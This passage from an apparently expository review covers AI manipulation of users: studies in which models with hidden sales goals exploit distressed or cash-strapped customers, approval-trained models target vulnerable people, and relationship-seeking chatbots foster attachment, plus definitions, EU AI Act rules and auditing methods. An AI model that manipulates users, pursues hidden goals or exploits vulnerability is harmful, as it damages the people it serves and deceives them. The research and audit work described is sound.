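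That link might exist because Claude responds differently to people in distress, or because those people ask for validation more often. Users usually sought out the risky answers themselves. To find out whether Claude singled out vulnerable people, researchers would have to send it the same request from people who differ only in how vulnerable they seem.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that vulnerable users can get worse answers even when training doesn't reward a model for exploiting them. After five models were trained to sound warmer, they had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models and were significantly more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness.

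### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

A business that runs an assistant on its website can also give it a goal hidden from customers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with such goals in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. In one example, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a \$150 voucher or a \$420 refund. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

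The researchers compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They measured how often the assistant used the customer's statement as a reason to take the option it was promoting, or as pressure to decide. With $e$ as that rate, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

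For example, if the goal raises the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 2% to 8% for the others, $\tau$ is 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary salesmanship that is equal in both groups.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. Across the nine open models, the effect was 6.7 points for distressed customers and 10.4 for those short of money. For the newest Gemini model, it was 19.4 and 21.6. The assistants' most common tactic with customers short of money was to describe the cost as a saving or an investment. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who said they did.

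GPT-5.4-mini used the same information in the opposite way. It promoted the hidden goal in 31% of replies, but was less likely to use money as a lever when the customer had little of it. In one case, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the goal to anyone.

This is good evidence that newer models will exploit a weakness when it serves a goal, and that developers can build models that don't. But the customers were invented and stated their situation outright, so the models didn't have to infer it. The business also gave the models their goal, so they didn't learn it from feedback.

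The study didn't measure whether real customers would have followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people got advice from a model with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Jiang and colleagues also report that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found, in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

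### Four weeks with a friendly assistant

An assistant can also affect people without knowing much about them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. For four weeks, 2,028 adults across the UK talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each person got one of five versions of the model, whose internal activity the researchers had adjusted to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest.

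At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more likely to want AI companionship in future.

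In all, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of one that avoids relationships. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve people's emotional or social health.

The trial also varied whether the model could use its earlier conversations with the person. People clearly noticed the difference, but the memory mostly had no effect on how much they liked the AI, how attached they became or how well they felt. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend.

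Information about a person therefore doesn't have to make an assistant more harmful. The model in this trial had a memory but wasn't rewarded in training for using it to keep people attached, whereas Williams and colleagues' model received more reward when it used what it knew. The trial's participants came from the general population, so memory could still have a stronger effect on people in crisis. The trial also suggests that a safeguard only for users who seem vulnerable would miss many people who become attached.

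### Using the estimate to protect people

The best argument for modelling vulnerability is that treating everyone alike can also cause harm. Someone in acute crisis and a novelist researching a scene need different replies, and a child may need different limits than an adult does. An assistant that doesn't try to tell them apart will be too permissive with some users or too restrictive with others.

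Sharma and colleagues' classifier gives some idea of how well a model can recognise distress. It rated vulnerability and other risks on a four-step scale from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. This standard is lenient, because rating someone in severe crisis as "moderate" counts as a success. A cheaper model screened the conversations first and removed just over 10% of those with a moderate or severe problem.

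False alarms are also a problem, because severe vulnerability is so rare that even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in crisis. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. If one in 300 conversations is severe, 30,000 conversations would include about 100 severe cases. The detector would flag 90 of those and 299 others, so only 23% of its alarms would be correct.

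If the assistant only asks how the person is doing or mentions a helpline, 299 unnecessary messages may be acceptable to reach 90 people. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if the assistant alerted a relative or locked the account. Age estimates involve a similar trade-off. An adult whom the system mistakes for a child might have to show identification to get full access, while a child it mistakes for an adult would get no extra protection.

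A person's vulnerability can also change. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility varied with how a message was framed, and concluded that it isn't necessarily a fixed trait. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. A stored label of how vulnerable someone is could therefore become wrong. For example, someone who resists a sales pitch might still give in to an assistant that sounds like a doctor.

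Detecting distress doesn't guarantee a helpful response either. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a system that switches to a warmer model when users are sad could give worse information to the people it is meant to help.

Protecting people also intrudes on their privacy, since the system has to analyse what they say at their most vulnerable, and a stored estimate could leak or end up in an advertising system. Sharma and colleagues limited this risk by publishing summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual conversations. Group summaries can show how common a problem is, but an assistant needs information about a particular user to help that user.

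Jiang and colleagues' work gives a rough measure of how much some of this access helps an auditor. They trained detectors to distinguish sales pressure that exploits a customer's situation from other sales pressure. Their best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the assistant's reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. Language models not trained for the task were right at most 62% of the time. The detectors missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting their distress involve many of the same words.

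Some protections don't require a model of the person. A developer could make an assistant less relationship-seeking for everyone, and Kirk and colleagues found that people gradually warmed to the versions that avoided relationships. GPT-6.1 Sol protects vulnerable customers from hidden sales goals by hardly ever promoting those goals. Such measures avoid false alarms and privacy harms, but they can't detect an emergency.

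### What the agent is rewarded for and who can check

Hiding the estimate from the assistant won't reliably prevent targeting. Williams and colleagues' model still found exploitable users after the researchers removed its notes about them, because the conversation contained enough information. An assistant has to read the conversation to be useful, so it will usually see such cues.

The assistant's objective therefore matters more than whether it has information about a person's vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues tested the same models on the same customers with and without a sales goal, and the goal made most of the models more likely to exploit distress or a lack of money. Farquhar and colleagues want to remove this kind of incentive. A less ambitious rule would let an assistant use an estimate of vulnerability to be more cautious, but never to increase sales or approval ratings. To enforce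 that rule, developers would have to keep users' approval from rewarding the behaviour they want to prevent. Williams and colleagues' filters only partly achieved this.

Someone also has to be able to check how the assistant treats people, which is an argument for explicit models of the person despite the privacy risk of storing them. If the assistant keeps an explicit estimate, the user could see and correct it, and an auditor could compare how the assistant treats people with high and low scores. A tendency to target people who like red leaves no such record, because it exists only in the network's weights.

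The conversation alone may not show who is responsible for sales pressure. When Jiang and colleagues told assistants to hide their sales goal, detectors trained on openly pursued goals could still recognise exploitation, but they could barely distinguish pressure a business had requested from pressure the model had produced unprompted. Two people who judged 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. The detectors did considerably better when they were also trained on hidden goals. The researchers suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

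A direct test would train some copies of a model to give advice that users approve of immediately, and others to give advice that users judge good a month later. Half of each group would also get an estimate of the user's vulnerability. If the estimate made advice worse under one objective and better under the other, that would be strong evidence that whether the estimate protects people depends on the objective. Users' later judgement would be an imperfect measure, since most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

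## Where acceptable influence ends and how it could be checked

The definition of influence used so far leaves out consent, awareness, intent and harm to the person. Anyone who wants to forbid manipulation has to decide which of these matter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they draw on four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether it hides what it is doing, and whether the person comes to harm. The paper doesn't settle on one definition, because each criterion is hard to measure and gives odd results in some cases.

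### The four criteria

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so raises its reward during training. Designers can look for this incentive with a causal diagram, as Farquhar and colleagues do. But a language model may also copy manipulative behaviour from novels and internet text, which designers can't detect from the reward alone. Many useful systems also have an incentive to change people. For example, software that chooses the order of maths exercises gets its reward by changing what students believe about maths.

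Intent is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. They add that this implies nothing about a system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. In one definition they review, a system intends a result if it

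- could have acted differently,
- can observe when the result occurs,
- foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- benefits from it.

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm is easy to judge by this standard because its planner explicitly predicts whether the person will switch bottles. Hong and colleagues' cook is harder to judge. It learned that putting down a plate tends to increase its reward, but it makes no separate prediction of what the person will do. Researchers could test such an agent by retraining it with partners who never pick up plates. If it stopped putting plates down, that would suggest the original agent did so for the effect on its partner.

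Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether a system influenced them, but people may be wrong about what it did, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert: that a system is running, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it.

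To measure harm, researchers need to estimate how the person would have fared without the influence. The person's starting point is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. Someone also has to decide what "without the influence" means. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People also disagree about whether bypassing someone's judgement harms them when the outcome is good. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations partly because opting out takes effort.

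### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They call it persuasion if the person knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not as a requirement, because a person can recognise a guilt trip while it is happening and many would still call it manipulation.

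Guilt trips are a problem for the three-way division. Someone who resentfully gives in to one has not been persuaded. They have not been coerced either, at least in the sense of being left with only one acceptable option, because they could still have refused.

The requirement could be kept by counting partly hidden influence as hidden, but it would then be very easy to meet. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where people are unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions. Someone may recognise a guilt trip and still underestimate its effect on them, but the same is true of a friend's honest advice. It seems better to say that openness makes influence easier to resist, without assuming that open influence is always acceptable.

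### Four cases compared

The table applies the criteria to four agents from earlier sections. None of the experiments was designed to measure manipulation, so the entries are judgements based on how each task worked.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Hidden from the person | Harm to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plate set beside a cook | Yes, soups the person delivers earn double | Unclear, because the agent makes no explicit prediction about the person | The plate is visible, but its purpose may not be | None likely |
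| A cook blocked from the onions | Yes, tomato soups earn double | Probably, because the agent blocks only when it estimates that the partner is after onions | The blocking is visible, but the reason may not be | None by the score, but the cook loses an option |
| A robot arm that holds out for its own bottle | Yes, that bottle earns an extra point | Yes, it plans around the chance that the person will switch | The disagreement is visible, but the estimate of how easily the person gives way isn't | None in the experiment, but possible if the person needed the other bottle |
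| A car that merges to slow a driver | Yes, slowing the driver earns reward | Yes, it plans through the driver's response | Less so with each encounter | Lost progress |

All four agents have an incentive, so that criterion doesn't distinguish them. Ranking them by covertness gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by harm. The person who picks up the plate may never realise why it was there, yet this is the least objectionable case. The driver can see the car cutting in and soon learns what it is doing, but loses progress whenever the manoeuvre works.

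Every agent in the table would probably be acceptable under a definition that required all four criteria. The plate, the blocking and the arm did no clear harm, and the car became less covert as drivers got used to it. A definition that counted all intentional influence would rule out at least the arm and the car, even if the arm were steering someone away from a bottle too heavy to lift.

Blocking the onions is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because it takes an option away. A cook who can't reach the onions may rationally decide to use tomatoes. So an agent that hasn't manipulated someone may still have treated them unacceptably.

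### What consent and disclosure would change

Consent given beforehand could change the verdict on three of these cases. A cook might say, "Stop me if I go for the onions, because I keep forgetting that tomatoes are worth more." Blocking would then help the cook do what they had decided to do. Someone using the robot arm might likewise ask it to resist if they reach for something unsafe. The cook could still change their mind halfway through the game, so they would also need a way to withdraw consent.

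The car can't get consent this way. Its passenger may have agreed to how it drives, but the driver in the next lane hasn't and can't opt out of encountering it.

Disclosure affects the cases differently because some kinds of influence depend on people not knowing about them. If the agent said, "I've left you a plate," the person would have just as much reason to take it. If it told its partner that tomato soups earn double, it might not need to block anyone. But if the arm announced that it would give way to anyone who persisted, more people would probably persist, as some did once they had learned this about the table-carrying robot. Sagheb and colleagues designed their car to keep its influence by being hard to predict, so accurately announcing its next move would remove much of that influence.

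Designers could ask whether an influence would still work if the agent explained it to its partner. If it wouldn't, they have good reason to look more closely. But an influence can pass this test and still be unacceptable, since a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. It applies to companies that sell AI systems and to organisations that use them. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system if all of the following are true:

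- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it can apply even if the person's ability to make an informed decision is not impaired. A company that breaks either rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

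The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned them because they earned users' approval. It also extends to attempts that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip could be banned if it did enough harm.

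Harm is the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not serious enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not covered, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A system could also use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it did so transparently and users freely agreed.

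These conditions would treat the cases in the previous section differently. Encouraging a man with an addiction to take methamphetamine could easily lead to significant harm. An airline customer who took the voucher instead of the refund would lose \$270, which may not count as significant harm unless the assistant did the same to many people. The Commission also says that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", so a system that targets lonely people would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

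Consumer law may cover some milder cases. It doesn't require significant harm, and even accurate information can count as misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. That could apply to a shop's assistant that truthfully recommends one product without mentioning a better one.

Franklin and colleagues criticised a 2023 draft of the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They argued that a system could change what someone likes now, and the harmful behaviour might follow much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, but the Commission partly addresses the criticism by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, as well as harm that takes time to appear.

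### Whether the ban covers physical steering

Article 5 isn't limited to speech or text. The Commission's examples include physical sensations too subtle to notice, and a care robot that forces older people into activities and seriously damages their mental health. A robot that influences people through its movements could therefore break the law. The cases of the plate, the blocked onions and the two bottles would still fall outside Article 5, because nobody was likely to suffer significant harm.

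A car that merges aggressively could cause serious injury, but the ban might not apply to it. A court would have to accept that cutting in front of someone is a manipulative technique and not just bad driving. The Act also has a separate rule for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, including motor vehicles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the few articles that apply to such systems, and Article 5 isn't among them. A literal reading therefore leaves high-risk driving systems to vehicle-safety law.

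The July amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment didn't change the wording of the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

Research on systems that are not yet on the market is exempt from the ban, unless it involves tests under real-world conditions. Companies can therefore study manipulative techniques in a laboratory.

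### Companies' own rules

AI companies have also written rules for their own models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out capabilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Because the threshold concerns a model's capability to cause harm on that scale, a household robot that pressures one person would fall far below it.

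OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should treat individual users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the disclosure test above.

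These rules cover more than the EU's ban because they don't require significant harm. But a written rule doesn't show how a model behaves, so someone still has to test the model.

### Comparing people with and without steering

The most direct check is to compare how people behave with an agent that steers them and with one that doesn't. In the bottle experiment, the share of people who changed goals at least once was 63 percentage points higher with the adaptive arm than with the arm that only followed. This difference roughly measures the adaptive arm's influence, but it doesn't show whether that influence was acceptable.

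Such comparisons are harder outside the laboratory. Studying a product's actual users gives the most realistic results, but companies have little reason to provide access. Auditors can instead test the product with simulated users, which avoids experimenting on people but depends on guesses about how people would respond. Laboratory studies with real people give researchers more control, although Carroll and colleagues point out that the effects of manipulation may take longer to appear than a typical study lasts.

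### Changing what the agent believes about the person

An auditor can also keep the situation the same and change only the agent's estimate of the person. For example, the auditor could run two tests with the same bottles and the same joystick inputs from the person. By the rough calculation given earlier, the robot arm should hold out if it estimates that the person has a 60% chance of switching at each step, and give way if it estimates a 20% chance.

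A helpful agent should change its behavior according to what a person wants and knows, so the auditor needs to vary the agent's estimates of those things separately from its estimate of how easily the person gives way. The agent is adapting to its partner's goal if it fetches different ingredients because it thinks the partner wants a different soup, but it is choosing whom to pressure if it pushes harder only because it thinks the partner will yield.

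This check is simple when the agent stores an explicit estimate that an auditor can edit. With a language model, the auditor has to change the notes or messages about the user instead. Williams et al. and Jiang et al. both exposed targeting this way.

### Asking people whether they approve

Companies could ask people beforehand how they want to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Influence would then be judged by what people say they want. But a platform that profits from users' time has a conflict of interest, and it might be unethical to respect some preferences.

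Approval given afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because the influence may have changed the person's standards. Bob, who came to believe conspiracy theories, would approve of the recommender that converted him. Asking people both before and after the influence would at least reveal when their answers conflict.

People also can't judge an agent's influence without knowing what happened. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had people rate an AI's advice and then rate it again after learning that the AI had been pursuing a hidden goal. Ratings fell, including among people whom the researchers had already warned during the conversation. Someone who says they are happy with an agent's influence might therefore answer differently once they know the agent's aim.

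### Showing people the tactics

That experiment mainly tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic and asked an AI for advice. The researchers had instructed the AI to secretly pursue a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

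About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, DISARM warned users that the AI could be manipulative, then labeled any reply that used a manipulative tactic. When users clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary kept track of the whole conversation.

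Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved toward the AI's goal by an average of 15.3 points with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30 for those with the ordinary window.

Seeing the tactics didn't make most people confront the AI. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and its arguments in 28%. They carried on with the conversation in about 40%. The more often people carried on, the further they tended to move toward the AI's goal, though those who did so often may have been easier to persuade from the start.

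This is strong evidence that disclosure can reduce the immediate effect of manipulation in a conversation. It is less clear which part of the interface helped, because participants got the warning, labels and explanations together. The AI also had instructions to back off when people resisted, so some of the benefit may have come from weaker pressure. Since the AI was manipulative in both groups, the experiment doesn't show whether DISARM would make people distrust an honest adviser.

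The largest practical obstacle is identifying the tactics. The AI chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. An outside auditor wouldn't normally have access to such a plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies. Two researchers agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

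The same approach might work better for robots with explicit planners, because the plan already contains the information a person would need. The arm in the bottle experiment could display which bottle it prefers, why, and its estimate of how likely the person is to give in. Someone who saw that the arm was persisting because it rated them as likely to give in might push back, or might decide that its reason for preferring that bottle was good enough. No one has run this test with a robot that steers people through its movements.
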